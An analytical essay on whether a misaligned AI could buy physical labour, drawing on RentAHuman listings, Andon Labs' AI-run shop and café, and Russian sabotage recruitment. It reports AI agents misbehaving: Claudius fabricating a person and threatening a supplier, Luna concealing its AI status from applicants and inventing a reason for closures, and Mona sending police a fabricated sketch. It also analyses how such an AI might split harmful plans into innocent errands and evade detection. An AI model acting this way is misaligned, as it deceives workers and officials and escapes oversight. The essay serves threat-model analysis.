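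The researchers then tested whether a marketplace could catch such listings with simple rules. They wrote seven, based on particular wording or on combinations such as a low price and many places to fill. Together these flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers judged only one a false alarm. They concluded that the site had no effective screening in its first weeks, since even requests for a hundred accounts with shared passwords had stayed up.

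The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the authors wrote them after reading and labelling all the listings, then tested them on the same ones. The authors also accept that a careful poster could get past the rules. In their figures, at least 16 of the 51 correctly flagged listings are not assigned to any of the six types. Still, the rules cost little to run, and a site that used them would lose almost no honest business.

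They would do less against a misaligned AI that hired people for lawful work. A request to deliver a spare part contains no suspicious wording, whatever machine the part is for. JURIST describes a related risk, that an agent could divide a harmful plan into small errands for different workers, none of whom would see anything wrong. Reading the listings one at a time would not reveal the plan either.

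Unlike the workers, a marketplace can see everything one account posts. It can compare the errands, limit how fast the account adds new ones and keep the payment records. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend such rate limits, human approval for riskier listings, and labels that tell workers when a listing came from software. None of these measures would catch a patient hirer that spread its errands across several sites. But each site would hold another set of records, and records can leak even when no one is looking for the hirer. The March leak that PointGuard AI describes included customer identifiers from the payment company Stripe.

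### When the worker does not know

If an errand turns out to be part of a crime, the worker may have committed the criminal act unknowingly. English law has long handled such cases through the idea of an innocent agent, a person whom somebody else uses to commit a crime that the person knows nothing about. Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates this with the case of a man named Saunders, who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part of it and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder although his wife, as an innocent agent, had handed over the apple.

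The principle shifts responsibility to whoever planned the crime. If an AI planned it, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because the law treats an AI as software or property and does not recognise it as having a guilty mind. Krook imagines a user who asks an AI agent to make a lot of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run its meetings and paperwork. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers are liable only if they knew, so nobody might be liable.

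Krook goes through five scenarios, including ones with a criminal user, an unidentifiable user and a team of AI agents. Each involves a user, an AI, a developer and a hired worker, which makes 20 verdicts on liability. He finds clear liability in one, for the user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party is not liable. Five of those nine concern the AI itself, which makes the total less alarming.

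A worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking about it may count as having known. If the police cannot identify the user, the worker may also be the only person they can find, and Krook thinks this could give them a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Krook proposes making users and workers liable for commonly known risks even without criminal intent. At present, a worker is legally safest if he really knows nothing, which suits a secretive hirer. Krook's rule would affect the labour supply by giving workers a reason to turn down hirers they cannot identify, or to charge them more.

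JURIST points out that the law has not settled whether the worker's contract is with the developer, the owner of the account or the marketplace. This could expose a misaligned AI that hires through its user's account. An unpaid worker or the police would probably contact the user first, and the user may not have known about the job.

Close supervision also creates a legal risk. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST argues that the more exactly software dictates a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. A court that agreed would have to identify an employer, and it would look for a person or a company.

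### Why the older platforms matter more

RentAHuman's poor completion record is fairly weak evidence of what labour an AI could buy elsewhere. The study covers the site's first two weeks, and 57% of the listings date from the first five days, when many visitors were trying out something new. An AI also doesn't need a special site. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that an agent with a login and a payment card can hire through Fiverr or Upwork, and Bengt, an AI agent run by Andon Labs, hired somebody to assemble a gym.

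Mehta and Deshkumar compare RentAHuman with older platforms. Fiverr and Upwork also hold payments in escrow, are open to anybody and accept almost any kind of task. They rate both older sites as having partial access for software and partial physical reach, and RentAHuman as having both in full. That rating describes what RentAHuman allows, but posters made little use of its physical reach. A misaligned AI would probably value workers with a record of finished jobs more, and a newly opened site could not offer many of them.

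RentAHuman does not look unusually criminal compared with an older freelancing site. The paper cites research from 2011 and 2012 that classed about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com as abuse, such as creating fake accounts. Its own broadest count for RentAHuman is 17%. The two studies used different definitions, so the gap may mean nothing, but there is no sign here that AI agents post a worse class of work than human hirers already did.

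The number of applicants is also weaker evidence of a reliable workforce than it seems. One listing drew 7,815 applications, but applying is free, and the study did not measure how many applicants would have turned up, done the job properly or come back the next day. An AI trying to keep machines running would need workers who do all three. The study has at most 25 on-site listings and gives no separate completion figures for them.

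Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed work published up to August 2026 and found the same imbalance across AI agents generally. They concluded that there was more convincing evidence that agents were gaining means of acting than that they could finish tasks reliably or recover from mistakes. RentAHuman has since moved towards jobs that would better test reliability and recovery. According to Y Combinator, the company now collects data for AI and robotics firms and has tried out an AI-managed laundromat, where someone has to deal with broken machines. RentAHuman has not said how often the machines break or who repairs them.

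## Andon Labs: AI managers with human employees

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, has published far more than RentAHuman about what happens after an AI hires somebody. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, began with a vending machine and went on to a shop and a café with human staff. They are a good source on how their agents fail, because they report mistakes freely. Their praise for the agents calls for more caution, because in September 2026 they made the software behind these businesses available to other companies.

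### A shopkeeper with restocking on call

In spring 2025, for *Project Vend*, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a little refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. When it needed something done by hand, it messaged Andon Labs, whose staff restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee. Claudius did not have to find these workers or judge their competence.

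Claudius still lost money. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. On 31 March it invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It could not carry out the threat, because its email tool could not send real emails. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

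Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff stepped in regularly. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, a second phase of Project Vend later added a newer model, inventory tools and a customer database, after which the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better.

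The gains were in buying, pricing and keeping records. Claudius's restockers worked for the company running the experiment, so even large profits from the vending machine would be little evidence of how an AI manages strangers.

### A gym on the roof

Andon Labs asked Bengt, the AI agent in its own office, to assemble a small gym on the office roof, and Bengt had to find a stranger to do it. Bengt had a phone and a computer with full internet access. According to the website Progkids, it could also use a bank account without restrictions and watch the office's security cameras.

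Bengt, an AI, looked for a worker online, and one turned up by the end of the week. Bengt phoned the worker with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching him.

Andon Labs called the man afterwards. He already knew about the AI, because the caller who had confirmed the details "sounded like a bot", and he thought it was funny. He had no complaints, and said that the booking had been easy, the payment had been fast, and gig work is fairly automatic anyway.

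Unlike the model in the TaskRabbit episode, Bengt got what it paid for, and the job was physical. It was also about as easy as building work can be, because the company controlled the site and a camera can show whether a gym is standing. The high pay may explain some of the worker's good humour. One job is too few to estimate how often such hiring would succeed. But this worker apparently recognised an AI by its voice and carried on, so an AI may not need to pass for a person to get an ordinary errand done.

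### A shop with a three-year lease

A shop needs staff every day it opens, whereas assembling a gym takes a day or so. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco neighbourhood, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of it. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna received a company credit card and instructions to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, although the founders didn't expect one. Andon Market opened in April 2026.

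Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. It manages the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the messaging service Slack. To buy a book, candle or board game, customers pick up a wired telephone and tell Luna what they want.

Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. By August it had hired three people.

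Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. The store was more open with customers, and Moneywise's *'It feels dystopian'* describes a welcome sign that read "First AI run store!!!". The founders said in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, that the employees also knew an AI managed them.

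Luna had an ordinary recruiter's motive for concealing that it was an AI, which was to get more applicants, and a misaligned AI would have the same motive. But concealment is harder to keep up in a lasting job than in a ten-minute call, because staff will eventually wonder why they have never met their manager. Luna's applicants could also look up a real company that would employ them. Luna's success in hiring is therefore weak evidence about whether people would take a steady job from an AI with no such company behind it.

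### Lost shifts and broken mugs

The day after opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. The shop later began closing at weekends. When asked why, Luna said the break would let the team rest while the business was new.

The founders found a different cause. Luna had a scheduling tool that showed people were due to work at weekends, but it had lost track of the tool and started keeping the schedule in its own notes, which became a mess. After talking with employees, it decided not to open, then came up with a reason that sounded like a policy. Someone relying only on Luna's answer would have mistaken a clerical error for a decision made out of consideration for employees.

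Some of Luna's other mistakes were unrelated to memory. It chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it could not use a location menu on the review site Yelp. It also ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale.

In June two members of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors emailed Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and sometimes did not reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

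Luna had not let anyone else take payments, so when it went offline the shop could not make a sale, even with a person there. A human owner would probably have arranged for someone else to take payments while they were away.

### Seventeen late arrivals

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report on the case, the handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and lost track of the handbook. The shop opened 68 minutes late on one shift when the employee was working alone.

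There were other problems besides lateness. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion the employee announced a second trip, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. TechFeed lists ignoring instructions and leaving the shop floor without permission among the complaints.

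This is the closest these experiments come to guarding. Luna could see that the shop was about to be empty, order the employee to stay, and keep a record of that order, but it could not stand behind the counter itself or send a supervisor.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna found the handbook but at first proposed only a verbal warning. The researchers pointed out that Luna had already held several formal conversations with the employee, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at the company checked the recommendation and carried it out.

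In a post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs said that to its knowledge this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human, but admitted that "we had to remind her to act". Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. A colleague of the dismissed employee seems to have felt little pressure at work. He told Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

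Luna had the cameras and the time to watch everyone, and it still overlooked the pattern in a staff of three.

### The same decisions with newer models

Luna may have been a weak manager because it ran on a weak model, but reports differ on which model it used. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names the later Claude Opus 4.8. If TechFeed is right, Luna lost its handbook even when running on the newer model.

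Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven AI models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models were generally more consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs gave no reason for the difference. The company also tried GPT-4o, an older model that critics had accused of agreeing too readily with users. GPT-4o chose dismissal in only 20% of runs.

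These replays cover one employee and a few runs per model. They also prompt the model for a decision, whereas Luna's main failure was not raising the matter for months. A model can be firm when asked to decide and still never raise the matter itself.

The models handled hiring worse. Luna wanted to replace the dismissed employee with an applicant who had missed the first interview and might not have been qualified. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person, and they treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's conduct, they asked to check references before hiring in 18 of the 21 replays.

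Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant did not get the job, only because Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check.

In most runs, the models identified the need for a reference but went ahead without one. For an AI that needs dependable staff, this is more worrying than forgetting the reference. It is less of a problem for an AI that can hire many people and dismiss them quickly, but the months of lateness show that Luna was also slow to dismiss people.

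### $60,000 left

The shop has made sales but no profit. According to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained by mid-September, and monitors in the shop show its exact revenue. That revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers.

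A fall of $40,000 in about five and a half months is roughly $7,300 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last about eight more months, while the lease runs for three years. The money could last longer, because some of the $40,000 was spent on opening the shop. It is unclear how much of the rent and wages came out of Luna's budget.

These losses would matter to a misaligned AI only if it depended on the shop for income. An AI that earned money from software could afford to run a shop like this indefinitely, as Andon Labs can afford to for research. Andon Market is poor evidence that an AI can support itself by running a physical business, but Luna's staff still received their wages.

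### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs started a second workplace in April 2026, partly to learn whether an AI manager could do the job outside the United States. The company signed a lease in Stockholm and gave control of the premises to an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona's duties include finding suppliers, setting prices, hiring staff, keeping the accounts and applying for food permits. Human baristas make and serve the coffee.

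A café is harder to run from a distance than a gift shop because food spoils and the equipment limits what the staff can cook. Mona bought a lot of tomatoes two weeks before the café opened, and they rotted. It later ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they told it the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

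Mona's staff could correct it because they knew what was in the kitchen, but the officials who received its paperwork did not have that kind of knowledge. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* recounts how Mona applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and included a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. An AI that wanted to stay unnoticed would risk drawing attention to itself by sending the police a false sketch that they could easily check against the street.

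Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Those figures cover only the first weeks and include startup expenses, so they don't show whether the café could eventually cover its costs.

Mona and Luna were both lenient with their staff, although they ran on models from different companies. According to TechFeed's summary of an earlier Andon Labs post, they had approved all 26 leave requests and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The employees may have liked this. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, a San Francisco clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

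### The company behind the manager

Andon Labs' AI-managed businesses have had a good deal of human help, which Petersson's description, as reported by Fortune, leaves out. He described businesses that hire staff, manage supplies and pass government labour inspections with no human making the decisions.

Andon Labs signed both leases and supplied the starting money. It also legally employs everyone at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and normal legal protection, and it says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This is a decent way to run an experiment on people, but it also removes some of the difficulty a misaligned AI would face in persuading workers to trust it. Staff could expect their wages even if Luna forgot them or made a terrible decision, and they could sue the company if anything went wrong.

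The arrangement probably weakened Luna's authority too. Luna could not make pay depend on punctuality without the company's agreement, and staff knew that humans had authority over it. Some of the lateness may therefore be due to the safeguards rather than the AI, but Luna could still have given a formal warning after the third late arrival if it had enforced its own handbook.

Luna also approved shifts on seven days in a row, which can require extra pay under California law. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have faced any claim. An AI without legal identity would need a person or company willing to accept that liability, who would then have a strong reason to watch the AI closely.

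Permits imposed a delay that neither intelligence nor hired labour removed. The founders had considered opening a café in San Francisco, but when they asked their AI agents for the fastest way, the agents found none that avoided months of permits. Petersson put the wait at four months in San Francisco and two weeks in Stockholm. Moving to another city solved the problem, and an AI with money might do the same if it had somebody to sign a lease there.

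People kept helping Luna after the opening. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written in Luna's voice, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to a "Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports Andon Labs' position that people intervene only if the AI does something illegal or unethical. But the company also intervened when Luna forgot a rule about lateness, which was neither illegal nor unethical. The Next Web observes that every important decision Luna had made by August followed a prompt from a human.

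A misaligned AI could not count on a patient company to remind it of its own rules, but it could assign a second AI to do so, since that reminder did not require a body.

### What memory would fix

Sorting the failures by what would probably fix them helps separate the faults of 2026 AI systems from the lasting effects of managing remotely.

| Failure | Would better memory fix it? | Would a person on the spot fix it? |
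|---|---|---|
| Lost rota and weekend closures | Yes | Partly, if staff could agree shifts themselves |
| Forgotten attendance policy | Yes | Probably, since a manager in the shop would notice |
| Shop closed until a late employee arrived | No | Yes, if that person had a key |
| No way to pay while Luna was offline | No | Only with authority to take the money |
| Eggs for a café with no stove | Only if Mona already knew the equipment | Yes |
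| Painter in Afghanistan | No | No, it needed better use of a website |
| Applicant with no reachable referees | No | No, it needed stricter judgement |

Luna's memory failures made headlines, but they look temporary and are a poor reason to expect AI managers to stay incompetent. Luna found its handbook when told to search, but wasn't in the habit of looking. Simple software could correct this. For example, a payroll program can count late arrivals and send an alert after the third.

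Managing from a distance causes problems that are harder to fix. Even if Luna had remembered every rule, it could not have unlocked the door for customers while an employee was 68 minutes late. It could have dismissed the person sooner or scheduled two people for each shift, though that would double the wages. Cameras do not fully replace being there. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up. Memory would have stopped it from repeating the request, but someone would still have had to check the floor the first time.

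Giving staff more authority would help them cope without a distant manager, but the manager would have to trust them more. An employee who could take payments would have sold the mugs, and one who could place orders would not have bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove. However, the employee with the snacks could already use a company card.

At Andon Market, the staff have gained some of this authority without anyone granting it. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction because he sensibly does not want to leave the shop floor unattended, and Luna has no way to make him go.

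## Russian sabotage in Europe: paid strangers directed from abroad

Unlike Luna's staff, who had a real company behind them, the people Russia's intelligence services have paid to carry out sabotage in Europe had no contract and no court to turn to, and many say they did not know who their client was. The campaign is the closest human parallel to a misaligned AI that pays strangers for physical work. The intelligence services have money and planners, but they have lost much of their own staff in the places where they want things done.

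Most of that loss followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after which NATO and EU countries expelled more than 600 Russian diplomats, around 400 of them intelligence officers under diplomatic cover. *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities* (2024), by the intelligence scholar Kevin Riehle, found that the war had dismantled a large part of Russia's intelligence apparatus. *White Paper on Russian Acts of Sabotage and Subversion* (Bryjka, Dyner and Kozioł, 2026), a study for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that Russia responded to the expulsions partly by hiring untrained amateurs, whom researchers often call "disposable agents".

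The British defence think tank RUSI compares Russia's new practice of paying strangers to carry out sabotage to the gig economy. In *Leipzig Sabotage*, RUSI analyst Emily Ferris calls the reliance on outsiders "somewhat of a necessary evil" while Russian military intelligence rebuilds its operations in Europe.

### Who took the jobs

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a list of attacks and plots in Europe that they attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the list contained 151 incidents since February 2022 and 172 perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and money was their main motive. Roughly 90% acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group.

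The 172 had little else in common. Forty-four had a criminal record and eleven were under 18. Around half travelled in from abroad for the job and left straight afterwards. Only 26 clearly supported the Kremlin, and most of those still took payment, so a remote hirer evidently does not need people who share its aims.

An AI may not need to identify itself either. According to the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study, from 2025, cited by Bryjka and colleagues, 58% of recruits did not know they were working for a foreign intelligence service. If that is right, people will accept even criminal work from a client they can't identify, which is worrying if the client is an AI. But much of what researchers know about recruits' motives and knowledge comes from what the recruits said after arrest. Someone facing an espionage charge has an obvious reason to say he did it for the money and never asked who was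 paying.

Bart Schuurman of Leiden University built a separate dataset of 145 people. His *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026) reports that more than a third of them took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries. In the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study, the share involved in at least two attacks was much higher, at 62%. The two teams chose their cases separately and may have counted involvement differently, so the true share is uncertain. By either figure, though, many recruits did more than one job.

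A hirer who cannot judge skill in advance has good reason to reuse recruits who have already been tested. ICCT found that recruits often began with simple tasks for very small payments, and that both the tasks and the pay grew over time. Luna's paid trial shift had the same purpose. An AI could test workers this way as well as a spy agency can, and more patiently, provided that a bad worker could do little damage by failing at the early jobs.

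### What Russia paid

RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* draws on a workshop with police, academics, journalists and policy experts in Warsaw in November 2025. It reports offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for the most serious crimes, such as murder. Payments were typically between a few hundred and a few thousand euros. According to ICCT, people who travelled for a job mostly received a few hundred euros, while Kremlin supporters often got several thousand, arguably because they were willing to do harder tasks.

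Bryjka and colleagues put the pay for arson and similar acts at around €10,000 per operation. Even if all 151 incidents had cost that much, the total would be about €1.5 million over four years. This excludes the cost of officers, intermediaries and recruits who took money and did nothing, but it is still a small sum for a state, so money was not the main limit on the campaign. The sum would also be small for an AI running many copies of itself, each as capable as a skilled professional.

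Some recruits never received what they had been promised. RUSI mentions an 18-year-old in Lithuania who expected €10,000 for an arson attack and got a used car. An ordinary employer who treated staff like this would soon have trouble hiring, but Russia could apparently carry on, perhaps because new recruits had no way to ask earlier ones whether they had been paid. An AI might also get away with this when buying a single errand, but a technician it needed for ongoing work would leave if it didn't pay.

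Supervision from a distance was weak. The Moscow Times (2026) cites a BBC report about Dylan Earl, who led a group that carried out an arson attack in London. His handlers reportedly cut his £9,000 payment because he had not waited for their final confirmation. They could penalise him only after the attack, when it was too late to control its timing.

The organisers also needed people to check the results. ICCT reports that in September 2024 one network in Lithuania sent two pairs of recruits, one after the other, against the same company, and the second pair failed. The network also used an intermediary in Spain and sent another man to assess the damage, so the two attempts involved at least six people. The Lithuanian authorities have since dismantled the network. A hirer who cannot see the site has to hire someone else to check the work, and that person may also talk.

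### Wide reach and poor secrecy

Paying recruits did let Russia act in many European countries. ICCT's list includes 31 incidents in Poland, 20 in France, 15 each in Germany and Lithuania, 12 in the United Kingdom and 11 in Estonia. RUSI cites a narrower count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found two cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The campaign therefore grew quickly in the years after the expulsions. An expert quoted in RUSI's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026) says that whoever directs such recruits need not be in "even the same time zone".

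It is less clear how often the recruits succeeded. The German broadcaster DW reports that the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study counted 110 incidents, of which 89 were carried out and 21 foiled. But in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, describes mass recruitment as having very low success rates and minimal costs.

Both could be right, because they measure success against different totals. Suppose a hirer approaches 1,000 people, ten of them act and eight of those succeed. The hirer has succeeded in 80% of attempts but less than 1% of approaches. The 89 also include petty vandalism, which is easy to carry out, and the researchers think there were many more foiled plots than the services have made public.

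Russia was more successful at extending its reach than at hiding its role. In *Russia's low-level agents*, Schuurman describes networks that seem designed to keep officers at a distance from the people who do the work, but the officers' security lapses sometimes exposed direct links. In *Ignorance, indifference, or incompetence* (2024), Riehle had already asked why Russian covert actions are so easily unmasked. RUSI also describes a case in which analysts traced three saboteurs' money back to a single source. According to RUSI's *Russia's espionage activity is soaring to Cold War levels*, Russia itself generally considers directing people remotely "unreliable".

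Governments have also become quicker to blame Russia publicly. Polish leaders did so within days of an attack in November 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Germany formally blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport in August. The attempt failed, although Ferris considers it much more carefully coordinated than the earlier arson attacks.

Deniability worked better in court. RUSI found that prosecutors often charge a low-level recruit only with the visible offence, such as arson, and not with taking part in a wider operation. The recruit goes to prison, and the case may never reach the person who hired them. There have still been many arrests. Poland's Internal Security Agency, the ABW, opened six espionage investigations in 2022, 13 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. It opened as many in the last two years (69) as it did from 1991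 to 2023. Since the invasion the agency has had 91 suspects, of whom 82 face espionage charges and 62 have been in custody at some point. These cases include ordinary spying as well as sabotage.

One arrest can also lead to others. Bryjka and colleagues describe how the investigation of a foiled plot in Poland uncovered another organised group, as we would expect from Shapiro's trade-off between control and secrecy.

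### A move towards professionals

In a report published in May 2026, the ABW described a "professionalisation" of Russian sabotage. In 2023 the Russian services relied mainly on one-off recruits. In 2024 and 2025 they put more effort into complex cells built on close-knit organised crime networks, preferred people with security-force backgrounds, and increased training inside Russia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* describes this as a move away from cheap amateurs.

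Later reports fit the trend, but they don't show that Russia has stopped using cheap recruits. In *Russia launches wave of sabotage attacks on weapons factories in Europe* (Kovalchuk and Tyshchenko, 2026), Western intelligence sources described a wave of attacks using members of local criminal gangs. But at the end of October, *Recrutați pe Telegram și plătiți în criptomonede* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reported on Moldovans recruited online and suspected of sabotage on Russia's orders.

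Members of a gang already know one another's skills, their leaders can supervise on the spot, and the gang can punish people who talk. The shift towards hiring gangs suggests that an AI needing difficult physical work might also do better to hire an existing organisation than to assemble strangers one by one. But a gang, like a legal employer, could keep the AI's money and do nothing.

Riehle disputes that Russia ever regarded its recruits as disposable. In *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, a January 2026 opinion piece in The Moscow Times, he argues that Soviet services also recruited untrained people for simple tasks, hoping that some would become productive over the long term. Those who did well got training and harder assignments. Letting them get caught would have wasted effort and alerted the other side.

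One of his examples is a pair of Japanese prisoners of war whom the Soviet Union recruited and sent home after the Second World War. The same KGB officer handled both in the early 1950s. One found work as a linguist for US Army counterintelligence and did serious damage. The other became an American double agent, though the Soviets thought he too was doing well. So a hirer who invests in workers at a distance can also be deceived by them for years.

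If Riehle (2026) is right, part of what the ABW calls professionalisation may be the more capable recruits of 2023 moving on to harder jobs. Schuurman's figures support Riehle insofar as they show that Russia reuses many people. An earlier version of Schuurman's article, which covered 127 people, was titled *Russia's disposable agents*, but the published version refers to "low-level agents".

Russia can use the same recruits repeatedly and still not protect them. Bryjka and colleagues call recruits "disposable" because their handlers abandon them after an arrest and find somebody else. The evidence seems to fit this reading best, but it comes from recruits who were discovered, and Riehle's main worry is about those who weren't.

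### The people nobody identified

Both datasets consist mostly of people whom the authorities or journalists identified, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The total number of people Russia hired is unknown. If it was 200, the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's dataset are 86% of them, but if it was 2,000, they are about 9%. The Polish arrest figures don't help, because they include only people the agency has found. Grimes's estimates of how often secrets leak had a similar weakness.

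The unknown part appears to be large. German authorities recorded about 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified the perpetrators, while ICCT's list has only 15 German incidents for four years. Some of the 320 may be unrelated to Russia, or may not be sabotage at all, but it would be surprising if none of the rest involved paid recruits.

Discovery also takes time. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 29 were older cases that had only just become known. A low count for recent months is therefore poor evidence that the campaign has slowed.

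Even the description of the recruits may be skewed. Suppose the police have a 10% chance of identifying a recruit after each job, and that a fifth of recruits do three jobs while the rest do one. The police would then identify 27% of the repeat recruits and 10% of the others. Repeat recruits would make up 40% of the dataset but only 20% of the people Russia hired. People who work in groups are also easier to find, because one arrest can lead to others, so the true share who acted with others may be below 90%.

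The datasets could also be biased in the other direction. If the recruits who last longest are good at avoiding attention, the datasets will contain too few of them. Nobody can tell from the known cases which effect is stronger.

### Paying for damage and paying for upkeep

An AI that needed its hardware to keep running would have to hire people for work quite different from the sabotage Russia paid for. Someone hiring people to cause damage needs only some of the attempts to succeed. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, so a hirer with money can tolerate very poor workers.

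Upkeep has to succeed repeatedly. If a cooling system needs one job done every week and the computers stop when it is missed, workers who manage it 90% of the time have a 35% chance of keeping the computers running for ten weeks. Workers as unreliable as the saboteurs in the previous example would have a chance of about one in ten million. The odds are better with real equipment, because it can usually wait a few days and a hirer can keep spare machines and a second technician on call, although somebody still has to install the spares and manage the technicians.

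Failed sabotage can also benefit the hirer. RUSI's workshop participants stressed that unsuccessful attempts still spread fear, occupy the police and show how governments react. Ferris makes a similar point about Leipzig, but adds that the attempt did not intimidate Germany, which soon afterwards announced more help for Ukraine. Failed maintenance has no such benefits, since the machines overheat if nobody repairs the cooling pump.

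A hirer also loses less if the police later catch a saboteur than if they catch a technician. Catching a saboteur a month after a fire doesn't undo the damage, but a technician found a month after repairing a cooling system can lead the police to computers that are still running, which they can then switch off. The saboteur can also leave the country the same day, as about half of the people on ICCT's list did, while the technician has to keep returning to the same address.

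Upkeep is easier to buy than sabotage in one important way, though, because changing filters is legal and no security service is looking for people who do it. The Russian campaign therefore probably overstates the risk to an AI of hiring people for lawful work. It also overstates how useful unreliable strangers would be to an AI that needed the same work done every week. The North Korean laptop farms, in which people host computers at home for months, are better evidence about hiring people for ongoing work.

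The campaign also offers little evidence about most of the physical work an AI would need. In the known cases, several recruits worked as couriers, but hardly any built anything, and none were paid to guard a site or maintain equipment for long.

### Somewhere to shelter

Russia can withstand exposure in a way that a misaligned AI probably could not. Its officers can direct people from home, where European police cannot arrest them. Two suspects in the November 2025 attack in Poland fled to Belarus. Russia can sometimes also recover officers who are caught. In a prisoner exchange in August 2024, it got back eight people, including a military intelligence officer whom Poland's internal security agency, the ABW, had detained in 2022.

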